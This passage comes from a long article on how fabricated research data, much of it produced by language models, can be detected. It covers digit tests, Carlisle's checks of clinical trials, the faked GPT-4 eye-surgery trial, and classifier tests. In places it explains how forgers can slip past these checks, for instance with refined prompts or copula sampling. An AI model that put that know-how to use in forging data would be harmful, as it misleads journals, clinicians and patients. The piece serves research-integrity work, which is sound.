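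Zhao and colleagues also hid the numbers inside a writing task. Six models each wrote 1,000 descriptions of a person wearing a coat, and the instructions told them to make the heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average heights were only 2 to 4 cm too large, but the standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. With a standard deviation of 0.9 cm, nearly everyone would be within 2 cm of the average, which anyone who knows how much adult heights vary would notice without counting digits.

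The order of the numbers can also be flawed when a model writes a list. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes repeated the same values every ten places when asked for a long list of random digits. Each digit then appears equally often, so the list passes a chi-square test, but checking the order would reveal the repetition. When the model received its earlier numbers and added one at a time, it tended to jump away from the number it had just given, whereas random digits repeat the previous digit a tenth of the time.

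### Favourite numbers and where they come from

Models overuse numbers such as 7 and 42, and Gu and colleagues suspect that this is because these numbers appear often in the training text. When prompted for a number from 1 to 100 without reasoning first, Qwen3 returned 42 every time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. At very high temperatures, the models began to break the required answer format, and their numbers still failed the tests.

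Later training seems to make models favor certain digits much more strongly, so training text can't be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues looked at the probabilities that models assigned to the digits 0 to 9 when asked for a random one. OLMo3-7B-Think, a small model trained to reason, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. In the version with only the initial training on text, every digit had a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%.

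Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a related bias in arithmetic. Digit frequencies in a 22-terabyte collection of training text closely followed Benford's law. They then gave six small open models seven kinds of calculation, with problems chosen so that each digit appeared 10% of the time in the correct answers. The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, and 8 and 9 were scarce. The first wrong digit in an answer was even more likely to be small, and the distribution of these digits was close to Benford's law.

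Shao and colleagues checked which digit each model favoured at successive layers. The preference for small digits appeared mostly in the last layers, in components called feed-forward neurons. In Mistral, switching off the 0.01% of neurons most biased towards the digit 1 cut that digit's share in one task from 21.6% to 10.7%. This corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed. The result is good evidence that these neurons cause part of the bias. It is less certain that they acquired it from the digits in the training text. Shao and colleagues do not claim to have shown this, and nobody retrained a model on text with evenly distributed digits to test it.

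If invented data have the same bias, a first-digit test will be of little use, because the model's small digits will resemble Benford's law much as the Bern students' did. Last digits are more promising, since real last digits don't usually favor 1. But the bias is slight. If 12% of last digits were 1s and the other digits were equally common, we would expect a chi-square test to reach the 5% threshold only with about 1,800 values. Few invented tables are that long. A strong preference like the one for 42 would be detectable with far fewer values.

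### Newer models

These problems persisted in several models released in early 2026. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five continuous distributions, requesting each number separately. For a sample of 200 numbers, a KS statistic above 0.096 is significant at the 5% level. When the models were simply asked for a number, their KS statistics ranged from 0.19 to 0.72.

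The highest score came from Claude Opus 4.6 on random numbers between 0 and 1, where its Wasserstein distance was 0.30. A program that always answered about 0.72 would get almost exactly the same score and distance, so the model probably gave about the same number each time.

Gu and colleagues saw something similar in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked each model 1,024 times to choose one of four computer servers to inspect, and explained that all four had to be equally likely so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. Both models chose one of the servers only about once in a thousand times.

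A better prompt removes much of the bias. Guo and colleagues had each model write two random strings of 16 characters, shuffle each string, and compare the two. At each position, the model writes 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard character order and 0 otherwise. The 16 ones and zeros form a binary fraction between 0 and 1, which the model converts into a number from the desired distribution.

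The strings are far from random. In a separate test of six models, Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. But if both strings have the same bias, each is equally likely to have the later character, so the bias largely cancels out. This method had the lowest KS statistic in 24 of 25 comparisons. With it, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored below 0.096 on all five distributions, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved a great deal but stayed above 0.096 on all five.

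Number habits can change between versions of a model, so a list of one model's favourites may be useless for its successor.

### Number habits as a fingerprint

If each model produces its own patterns, they might identify it. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FLIPS* on 25 open models in 237 configurations, which differed in temperature, standing instructions and numerical precision, among other things. They asked each configuration to write random sequences of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or the words "car" and "sun". They calculated 57 statistics from each sequence, 31 of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators, and trained a classifier to recognise each configuration.

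Given 32 new sequences from one of the 237 configurations, the classifier identified the correct configuration 77% of the time, compared with at most 33% for an existing method adapted to the task. The classifier works because a model rarely gives the two symbols equal probabilities. For most pairs of symbols, the two probabilities were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps, so the sequence depended more on the model's own pattern than on chance.

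The classifier was much worse at recognising a configuration it had never seen. When 10% of the configurations were new, it flagged 41% of them as new, and only 23% of those it flagged were new. Suspect data sets pose a more basic problem. Richardeau and colleagues could query the model as often as they liked, always with the same prompt, but an investigator with a finished table has one sample, produced by an unknown prompt. A model's habits are consistent enough to identify it under controlled conditions, but identifying it from a spreadsheet of patients' ages is much harder.

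### What a random number generator changes

All of these signals depend on the model choosing the numbers itself. A model that can run code can instead write one line that draws 1,000 heights from a normal distribution with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The model then chooses only the two parameters, and a random number generator produces the heights. Their standard deviation will be close to 10 cm, and if the program records them to a tenth of a centimetre, their last digits will be evenly distributed.

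Running code does not guarantee correct sampling, as Gu and colleagues found. A random number generator calculates its output from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The Gemini models they tested wrote sensible code but usually set no seed, and the environment that ran the code apparently reset it to the same value each time, so separate requests kept returning the same results. When told to take the seed from the current time, Gemini 3.0 Pro did so and sampled correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes left out the necessary line.

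Models can generate random digits without running code if someone supplies a random seed. Given the seed and the generator's program, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the correct digit by written reasoning 94% of the time. When the models had to invent the seed, they went back to favouring certain numbers.

If a forger's code used a popular random seed, an investigator who guesses the code and the seed could reproduce the data exactly. Two supposedly independent data sets that share a seed may also contain identical runs of values. Neither check helps if the seed came from the clock and the code is lost.

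The forger also still has to choose the right distribution. If a program draws amounts evenly between 1 and 50,000, the digits 1 to 4 each begin about 22% of them and the digits 5 to 9 only about 2% each, which doesn't fit Benford's law. Anyone who knows the law can easily imitate it by raising 10 to a random power. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) studies ways to catch people who manipulate customs declarations with the law in mind. Making numbers perfectly random can also be a mistake, as it was with the fake odometer readings in the insurance study.

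## Invented patient records

Digit tests usually examine one column of numbers at a time. But each row in the raw data of a clinical trial describes a patient, whose name, sex, dates and measurements have to be consistent with each other. Someone who invents a trial has to get these connections right as well as the digits.

Raw data also give an examiner far more to check than a published paper does. John Carlisle, the anaesthetist who analysed Fujii's trials, later examined the data files of 153 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. He reports in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020) that the median file had 89 rows and 49 columns, whereas a typical paper describes its patients with about five averages per group.

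### What raw data let an examiner test

Real records usually have gaps, because patients miss appointments and staff forget to write things down. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, started with 23,843 Japanese hospital records, 49% of which lacked a body mass index (BMI) or a score for everyday functioning. But researchers often delete incomplete records before an analysis. Momosaki and colleagues did, and the 12,130 genuine records that remained had no gaps. A file without missing values therefore justifies little more than asking for the original records.

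Someone inventing patient records can fill a spreadsheet quickly by copying rows. Carlisle looked for copies by colouring cells according to their value, plotting each column in the order supplied, and sorting the rows in different ways. In one file of 536 patients, the copied blocks became visible only after sorting by age, height and weight. To test whether chance could explain a run of identical values, Carlisle used a computer to redraw the column at random many times and checked how often a similar run appeared.

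Dates in patient records should fit the calendar and hospital routines. A program that picks dates at random will put about 29% of planned operations on a Saturday or Sunday, when hospitals do few of them. Fields should also agree with each other, so a patient's age should match the date of birth, and the discharge should come after the admission. Genuine records also contain such errors. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, used a database of 6,388 operations at a hospital in Seoul and removed 27 because the patient was recorded as having left before the case began.

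Correlations between fields are harder to invent. Barr and colleagues described 13 fields to GPT-4o in words and asked it for records of 6,166 surgical patients. The model calculated every BMI correctly from the patient's height and weight, but the BMIs ranged from 11.4 to 66.2. Those extremes match the greatest height in the file paired with the lowest weight (199 cm and 45 kg) and the smallest height paired with the highest weight (150 cm and 149 kg). Taller people tend to weigh more, but the model had apparently chosen height and weight independently.

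Barr and colleagues then supplied the real averages and standard deviations. The new heights and weights each matched the real ones well, but the BMIs still varied too much. Their confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5.2, compared with 3.6 for the real patients. A missing correlation is easy to notice even in a small trial, because two unrelated columns of 100 patients will have a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of cases. It is harder to know which correlations to expect.

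The distributions can also have the wrong shape. In the data that GPT-4o produced from words alone, ages averaged 53.5, exactly halfway between the limits of 18 and 89, and half of the patients had received a blood transfusion, compared with 5% in reality. Real measurements also tend to include outliers. In Momosaki and colleagues' genuine sample, the median hospital stay was 24 days, but the mean was 32 because some patients stayed far longer. Fabricated lengths of stay drawn from a bell curve will lack this long tail.

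### Carlisle's method for baseline tables

Most published trials come without raw data, but nearly all include a baseline table, which gives each group's average age, weight and so on at the start of the trial. In a randomised trial, participants are assigned to groups by chance, so any baseline differences should be due to chance alone. The p-values for these differences should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

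For two groups with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ patients, the test statistic is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

Suppose each group has 50 patients and the standard deviation of their ages is 10 years. Mean ages of 52 and 58 give t = 3.0 and a p-value of .003. Mean ages of 52 and 53 give t = 0.5 and a p-value of .62.

Carlisle then combines the p-values for all the characteristics into one for the whole trial. A common way to do this is to convert each p-value into a position z on the bell curve and calculate, for k characteristics,

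Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

If five characteristics each have a p-value of .90, none of them looks odd alone, because one comparison in ten will be at least that close. But each z is 1.28, so the combined Z is 2.87, and groups would match this well by chance in only about two of every thousand trials. Forged trials may fail the test this way if the forgers think that the groups in a good trial should be nearly identical. A trial can also fail because its groups are too different.

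This calculation assumes that the characteristics are independent, but height, weight and BMI are not. If all five p-values of .90 came from essentially one measurement, they would be no stronger evidence than a single .90, which is unremarkable. Some trials also deliberately balance the groups when allocating patients, so the groups will look too similar even when the data are real. Misprints can also distort a p-value. If the trial with mean ages of 52 and 53 printed the standard error (1.41) in place of the standard deviation (10), the p-value would fall from .62 to .0006.

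Rounded averages can also distort the result. Carlisle calculates each p-value in up to three ways, one of which simulates the rounding, and keeps the value closest to .5, which is the least suspicious.

A statistical test can correctly detect a problem in data that were not fabricated. PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, had a baseline p-value below 10⁻²¹, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper after investigating. The patients were real, but some sites had not randomised them individually.

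In 2017 Carlisle applied the method to 5,087 trials from eight journals and found extreme p-values in more than 80, The Pharmaceutical Journal reported. According to Mo and colleagues, this strict threshold flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* credits the method with exposing fabricated data in the Schietroma group's papers, which had informed World Health Organization guidelines on giving oxygen during surgery. Journals retracted the papers, and the WHO revised its advice.

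### The audit of trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*

Carlisle checked all 526 randomised trials that *Anaesthesia* received between February 2017 and March 2020. Until 2019, the journal requested raw data only when something looked suspicious. It then began to request them routinely for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most papers. Carlisle counted duplicated data, impossible values and incorrect calculations as "false data", whatever their cause. He called a trial a "zombie" if the false data seemed bad enough to justify retracting a published paper.

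| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With raw data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without raw data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle's figures imply that 59 of the 137 files received after the change of policy, or 43%, contained false data. The high rate therefore does not seem to be due only to the journal requesting files from authors it suspected, though the choice of countries may have raised it.

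The three zombie trials found without raw data had unusually crude flaws. One paper reported 32 patient counts, all of them even, which would happen by chance about once in four billion papers. Another had miscalculated 21 of its 23 p-values, and the third had copied data and graphs from a published paper.

The baseline method did poorly here. A screen that flagged trials with a baseline p-value of .01 or below would have caught 12 of the 73 trials with false data (16%). It would also have flagged 13 of the other 453 trials (3%). Both rates are rough, because nobody saw the raw data for most of those 453 trials, and a low baseline p-value was often the reason for requesting the data.

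Carlisle alone decided what was false, knew who had written each paper, and admits to missing copies on a first look. One file took more than 24 hours to analyse. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, reviewed the results for 209 of the later trials. Carlisle's checks had raised concerns about 62 of them. The problems in 35 would have justified retraction, and the journal had raw data for all 35. The problems in the other 27 tended to have plausible innocent explanations, so even an expert who spent hours on some files raised many concerns that may have been false alarms. All these trials predate ChatGPT, so they show only how well raw data expose human error and forgery.

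### The invented eye-surgery trial of 2023

In November 2023 the eye surgeons Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare published an openly fake data set in *JAMA Ophthalmology*. They had asked GPT-4, in a version that could run code, to invent patients with keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. The data compared transplants of the cornea's full thickness with transplants of only its front layers. The surgeons asked for better results from the partial transplant, and GPT-4 produced them. A real trial of 77 patients, published in 2010, had found similar results for both operations.

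The journal *Nature* asked two researchers at the University of Manchester, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to screen the file. They found many patients whose names did not match their sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between eyesight before and after surgery.

In the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, Matthias Wjst, a medical researcher who obtained the file from the surgeons, listed seven flaws in the data. One was the mismatched names. No values were missing, patient IDs repeated in a way that made no sense, operations took place on weekends, and many patients were exactly 17 years old. Eyesight scores took only five different values, and the second and third digits of two measurements were unevenly distributed. The excess of 17-year-olds may come from code that drew ages from a bell curve and raised any age below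 17 to 17.

The examiners disagreed about the correlations. Wilkinson and Lu treated the lack of correlation between eyesight before and after surgery as a warning sign, while Wjst did not expect a strong one. Wjst's view is reasonable if the new cornea removes the main cause of the poor eyesight. Wjst thought most of the correlations looked fine but wondered why astigmatism was slightly related to whether the eye was left or right. Records of real transplant patients could have settled the question, and Wjst wrote that such data would be very helpful.

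Taloni called the result "scary" in an interview with Hanson (*AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*). Taloni pointed out that the surgeons had used only a simple prompt, while a real forger could keep asking the model to fix whatever looked wrong. Wjst considered the danger exaggerated, because a "quick & dirty" script had exposed the data. Wilkinson had asked other people to generate data sets with GPT, and told Hanson that all the sets so far had been "pretty poor". Wilkinson thought most forgers had little skill and wouldn't know what to ask the model for.

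However, Wilkinson told *Nature* that the data were superficially plausible, and Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the two examiners found the inconsistencies only after a thorough check. All three examiners knew that the data were fake before they started. A peer reviewer who suspects nothing may never look up which day of the week an operation took place, and most reviewers don't see the raw data. It seems, then, that GPT-4 had made forging data easy, but that anyone with the file and a reason to examine it could easily expose this forgery.

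### The 2025 follow-up

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues, now including Wjst, tested what happens when a forger does respond to criticism. They first had GPT-4o produce 12 "unrefined" data sets for three fictional studies of eye treatments. They ran 304 tests on these data sets, about 25 on each, and 103 of the tests (33.9%) showed a sign of fabrication.

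Twelve of these flags were for names that didn't match the patient's sex, 12 for first visits on weekends and 12 for correlations below 0.1 between study variables. Nine were for errors in calculating ages, seven for repetitive patterns in last digits, six for suspicious distribution shapes and four for values that should have been evenly spread but were not.

Taloni and colleagues next built a customised version of GPT-4o with detailed instructions for avoiding such flaws, and had it produce 12 "refined" data sets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) flagged a possible problem, a reduction of 86%. Four of the data sets passed as authentic, but some of the others still had suspicious distribution shapes.

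Eight of the 12 refined data sets failed, but this 67% detection rate means little without a false positive rate, and the study's abstract describes 24 synthetic data sets and no genuine ones. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of genuine data, 12 genuine data sets would raise about 15 flags in 304 tests, one more than the refined forgeries did. If the tests were also independent, about 28% of genuine data sets, or three or four out of 12, would pass 25 tests without a flag. On these assumptions, the tests flagged the refined forgeries about as often as they would flag real trials.

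The assumptions are crude. A genuine file should almost never contain many names that don't match the patients' recorded sex, so the false positive rate of that check is probably well below 5%. The rate could be higher for correlations and distribution shapes, since even experts disagree about what to expect. The result for the unrefined data sets is much more reliable, because they failed a third of all tests, far more than one would expect of genuine data. To measure how well the tests work on refined data, someone would have to mix forged files with genuine ones from similar trials and give them to examiners who don't know which is which.

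### Patient records from 2026 models

No published study seems to have repeated these forensic tests with models from 2026, but Momosaki and colleagues compared records invented by such models with real ones. In September 2026 they gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the averages, standard deviations and ranges from 1,000 real hip-fracture patients, but no correlations, and asked each model to invent 1,000 patients with plausible relationships between the fields.

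Simple checks would catch little in these files. No file had missing values, but neither did the real sample. In Claude's file, one patient began rehabilitation on or after the day of discharge, and 24 had more rehabilitation than the Japanese payment rules allow, even read generously. GPT's file had 44 patients with an unusual combination of fracture and operation. Gemini's file had none of these problems.

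The correlations were less convincing:

| Fields | Real | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Functioning at admission and at discharge | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |

Many of the correlations here are too strong, whereas those flagged in the unrefined GPT-4o data were too weak. The models may have exaggerated relationships that sound medically sensible. An examiner who looks only for missing correlations would overlook these, and nobody would know that 0.775 is too high without the real data. Classifiers trained on real and generated records also depend on genuine data.

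Gemini's averages were also suspiciously accurate. If a program draws 1,000 values at random from a distribution with the target mean, their average will typically miss the target by about 0.025 standard deviations. Claude's averages missed by 0.027, but Gemini's missed by only 0.001, so Gemini probably adjusted its numbers to hit the targets. Fisher noticed the same kind of excessive agreement in Mendel's pea data. Someone reading a forged trial couldn't make this comparison, though, because they wouldn't know the targets.

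Each model produced only one file, so the differences between models may not hold if each produced more. Nobody asked the models to deceive an examiner, and a forger who did might get fabricated data that is harder to detect.

### What journals and regulators ask for

*Anaesthesia* still requests raw data. From June 2023 to February 2024, the journal asked for the data and analysis code of trials that it sent to peer reviewers. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that the journal received data for 59 of 68 manuscripts (87%), but clearly received code for only 24. The request prompted six groups to find errors in their own manuscripts and another to withdraw its paper without sending anything. But Bramley did not have the resources to check the results against the data, and a forger with a language model can now produce a spreadsheet in minutes.

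Regulators have concentrated on trials that are still running. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration signed a three-year agreement with the company CluePoints to develop AI for overseeing trials, according to Mo and colleagues. CluePoints' software compares data across a trial's sites to find any that stand out. That comparison would not have helped at *Anaesthesia*, because the 35 trials with the worst problems all had only one site.

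Mo and colleagues describe INSPECT-SR, a set of 21 checks on whether a published trial is trustworthy. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, recommends that reviewers apply the checks before they extract any results. The checks do not require the trial's researchers to share raw data.

Wjst pointed out that an invented trial would have no entry in a study registry and no backup data to show an investigator. But a forger can easily register a trial that will never take place, and 33 of the 35 worst trials at *Anaesthesia* were registered. Hospital records are much harder to fake, but a journal needs the hospital's help to see them. Carlisle reports that *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty getting universities and other employers to investigate suspicious trials.

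## Classifiers that separate generated records from real ones

Momosaki and colleagues needed the real records to tell that some correlations in the invented hip-fracture files were too strong. An examiner who has genuine records does not need to guess which correlation to check, because a classifier can search all the columns at once for anything that separates the suspect records from the genuine ones. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into groups.

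### The two-sample classifier test

The usual reference for this test is *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* by Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016). It has four steps:

1. Label every genuine row 0 and every suspect row 1, and mix them.
2. Set some of the rows aside and train the classifier on the rest.
3. Have the classifier score each row that was set aside for how likely it is to be a suspect one.
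4. Calculate the AUROC of these scores.

If both sets of rows come from the same distribution, the labels are arbitrary and no classifier can beat an AUROC of 0.5 except by luck. A higher AUROC means the two sets are further apart. The scores have to come from new rows because a flexible classifier can memorise the ones it trained on.

*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains what a good classifier estimates. With equal numbers of genuine and suspect rows, the probability p that a row x is a suspect one satisfies

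p / (1 − p) = f_suspect(x) / f_genuine(x)

where f is how common such a row is in each set. A p of 0.9 means that rows like this are nine times as common in the suspect file.

For a single bell-shaped measurement, an AUROC of 0.99 would require the averages of real and generated records to be 3.3 standard deviations apart. With many columns, much smaller differences in each column are enough. If a survey had 68 unrelated questions and each one alone gave an AUROC of 0.61, a classifier that combined them could reach 0.99.

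A low AUROC shows only that the classifier used found no difference. Logistic regression, a common choice, gives each column a weight and adds up the results. It will not detect men listed as wives if the file has the right numbers of men and wives. Classifiers built from decision trees can detect such combinations, and *XGenBoost* (2026) tries 32 settings of such a classifier before measuring its AUROC.

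A high AUROC shows that the two sets differ, but not that either is fabricated. The test therefore needs a trustworthy genuine sample from the same population, recorded in the same way. An examiner can check how much ordinary differences between genuine sources matter by running the test on two genuine samples, such as records from two hospitals. If the AUROC for those samples is 0.95, then an AUROC of 0.95 for the suspect file is no reason for suspicion.

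Researchers were using classifiers to look for invented data before ChatGPT. Bradshaw and Payne (2021), in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, started with the copy numbers of 17,156 genes in 100 real tumours. They invented 50 more tumours by each of three methods and trained five kinds of classifier on half of the data. Accuracy on the other half ranged from 58% to 100%. Two-thirds of the test tumours were real, so labelling every tumour real would give 67% accuracy. One classifier labelled them all real when the fakes took each gene's value from a randomly chosen real tumour.

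Bradshaw and Payne then replaced the gene values with the frequencies of their first two decimal digits. Accuracy now ranged from 82% to 100%, and one classifier's accuracy on the fakes that mixed real tumours rose from 70% to 99%. Tumours gain or lose long stretches of chromosome, so neighbouring genes often have the same value, and that value's digits are counted many times. Mixing genes from different tumours breaks up these runs of equal values, which probably explains the improvement.

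The researchers also wanted to test the method on real fraud, but the data behind retracted papers were mostly missing or unusable. Their classifiers trained on fakes made by the same method as the ones in the test, which is another advantage that an investigator lacks. The two-sample test trains on the suspect file itself, so an investigator can use it without knowing the forger's method.

### Survey answers from 37 language models

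*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) applied the test to language models. It used a 2020 survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their attitudes to change, their engagement and their performance at work. The study described 100 of these employees to 37 models, the newest from mid-2026, and asked the models to answer as each person would. Each description had 11 details, such as age, education and whether the person was a manager. The study then used two classifiers to try to separate each model's answers from the human ones. The median AUROC was 0.99, and the model hardest to detect had an AUROC of 0.97.

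The models' answers varied too little. Within a questionnaire, one person's answers had an average standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for the models. The models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often. The invented heights of people in coats also varied too little.

The answers were also too coherent. The questionnaires are divided into subscales that measure related but distinct things, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping out more generally. To check whether two subscales are distinct, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the heterotrait–monotrait ratio:

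HTMT = typical correlation between questions from different subscales / typical correlation between questions from the same subscale

Above 0.85, the two subscales are hard to tell apart. In the human data, 33% of subscale pairs exceeded this threshold, compared with 67% in the models' answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suspect that a model treats a person as generally "hardworking" and answers every related question accordingly, but they did not test this.

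The models also exaggerated one effect in the human data and produced others that the human data did not show. Employees with better attitudes to change tended to be more engaged, and engaged employees rated their own performance higher. Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, 0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16. For the median model, the indirect effect was 0.42. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then picked seven other chains of this kind that had no significant indirect effect among the employees. Four of them had a significant indirect effect in the models' pooled answers.

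That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the pool had 3,673 invented respondents and small effects become significant in large samples. Some of the seven effects may also exist in people but be too weak to detect in a sample of 263. However, the four effects also had to be larger than 0.10, and the typical model produced two of the seven with only about 100 respondents.

A reviewer could easily miss these flaws, because coherent scales and clear effects usually count as signs of good data.

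### Why a simple statistical method matched the best model

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also generated answers without a language model, using a Gaussian copula. This method stores how often people gave each answer to each question and how strongly the answers to different questions correlate. To invent a respondent, it draws one value z per question from bell curves with those correlations. It then converts each z into a percentile and looks up the answer at that percentile:

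answer to question j = F_j⁻¹(Φ(z_j))

Φ converts z to a percentile, and F_j⁻¹ gives the answer at that percentile among real people. For example, a z of 1 is the 84th percentile, so if 70% of people answered 3 or lower and 90% answered 4 or lower, the invented respondent answers 4.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the methods using a fidelity score from 0 to 1. The score combines answer frequencies, correlations between answers, the reliability of one scale, the indirect effect of attitudes on performance, and differences between groups such as managers and other staff. The best language model, minimax-m3, scored 0.81. A copula built from the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the 100 people's real answers scored 0.89.

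The copula does well because it copies frequencies and correlations directly, and the reliability and indirect effects largely follow from the correlations. It worked from real answers, whereas the models worked from descriptions of people. Some of the models were also shown examples of real people's answers, but they still did worse than the copula.

The two differed much more in detectability, with an AUROC of 0.98 for minimax-m3 and only 0.39 for a copula built from all 263 employees. The second figure is probably below 0.5 because this copula's averages match those of the whole group. If the people set aside for testing happen to score above those averages, the people left for training score below them. The classifier then learns to treat low scores as human and tends to rank the test records in the wrong order.

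This copula therefore had an unfair advantage, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not report an AUROC for the copula built from the other 163 people. Even so, a forger with a genuine data set could probably use a copula to invent rows that this test would miss. The language models' records were easy to detect partly because the models had so little real data to imitate.

### Writing many rows at once

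Asking a language model for many rows in one request, as a forger probably would, distorts the relationships between columns. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, gave two models the profiles of 2,000 people from the European Social Survey and asked for 19 numbers about each person, such as income and trust in parliament. The models wrote either one person or ten people per request. Robinson then compared the 171 correlations between these numbers with those of real people:

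| | Real people | Qwen3.8-27B, one | Qwen3.8-27B, ten | Llama-3.3-70B, one | Llama-3.3-70B, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlations | 0.193 | 0.360 | 0.459 | 0.355 | 0.596 |
| Average error | – | 0.183 | 0.278 | 0.187 | 0.415 |

Over three runs, writing ten people per request raised the error by 48–58% for Qwen and 114–127% for Llama. Most of the extra error came from exaggerated correlations. When Robinson shrank all the correlations by whatever single factor worked best, the error fell to about 0.10 for both request sizes.

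Robinson also tested whether the earlier records caused the distortion. The models received nine records of body mass index and daily sitting time and wrote a tenth. In some prompts the heavier people sat more, and in others Robinson paired the same numbers differently so that the heavier people sat less. Across many prompts, the correlation in Qwen's tenth records was 0.96 after the first pairing and −0.67 after the second. For Llama it was 0.84 and −0.33. Only the pairing differed between the prompts, so it must have caused the change.

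For Qwen, even one earlier record increased the error, although a single record contains no correlation to copy. It is therefore unclear how earlier records affect the error.

Hiding the earlier answers made the correlations more accurate but the individual columns less accurate. This fits the finding that models asked for random numbers do somewhat better in one long list than in separate requests. By contrast, Hou and Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that asking for every answer separately can get the frequencies for each question right while removing any correlation between answers that the person's profile does not explain.

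### Tables with unfamiliar columns

An editor who receives a spreadsheet about a rare disease may have no genuine records with the same columns. Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025) tried to build a detector for this situation in *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability*. They took 14 public tables on subjects from house sales to particle physics and added rows from four data generators. They converted each row into text, trained the detector on some tables and tested it on others.

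The detector had an AUROC of 0.69 and an accuracy of 66%, compared with 0.60 and 52% for a detector from the group's earlier paper, *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (2025). When the new detector was trained on tables from one field, such as finance, and tested on tables from another, such as science, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

The detector performed poorly partly because it had learned to recognise which table a row came from instead of whether the row was generated. A second classifier could identify a row's table from the detector's internal representation of it 99% of the time. When Kindji and colleagues changed the training to discourage the detector from learning to recognise tables, the second classifier's accuracy fell to 89% and the detector's rose from 59% to 66%.

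None of the four generators was a prompted language model, so these figures may not apply to tables that a chatbot writes. The detector also scores one row at a time, so it cannot detect duplicated patients or a column that varies too little. Averaging its scores over a whole table might strengthen a weak signal. But all the rows of an unusual but genuine table may look suspicious, and averaging would not correct that.

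### Language models as judges

One can ask a language model whether a table looks real instead of training a detector. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) gave two models 20 rows at a time from two US census data sets and from imitations made by three data generators. The Adult data set uses readable entries such as job titles, while the one from the American Community Survey uses number codes.

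The small model Llama 3.1 8B labeled 98.3% of the Adult tables real and every table from the other data set synthetic. Half of the tables in the planned design were real, so the model was right about half the time on each data set without distinguishing real tables from synthetic ones. It treated ordinary features of the genuine survey data, such as a few very high incomes, as signs of forgery.

Gemini 2.5 Flash classified all 50 of its Adult tables correctly, mostly by relying on contradictions between columns. In genuine Adult data, for example, an education of "10th" grade always has the code 6, but some imitations gave it the code 4. One generator also produced records that listed people as both husbands and never married.

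A logistic regression trained to distinguish rows in one of these imitations from real rows was right only 54% of the time, perhaps because it could not combine columns in this way. But Adult is a famous public data set, so Gemini may have learned its codes in training, which would not be possible with a private hospital file.

On the other data set, Gemini also made no errors when it had only the table. When Slokom and colleagues added summary statistics such as averages and correlations, Gemini detected none of the fakes from one generator and 25% of those from another, and labelled the rest real. Each of these results comes from only eight to ten tables, because usage limits and discontinued models disrupted the study. For the Adult data set, 90.6% of the planned requests failed.

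Both models' stated confidence was high whether they were right or wrong, so it doesn't help decide which verdicts to trust. The models are also weak by the standards of late 2026, and a current model may do much better. Again, no language model had written any of the fake tables.

### When the genuine sample is in doubt

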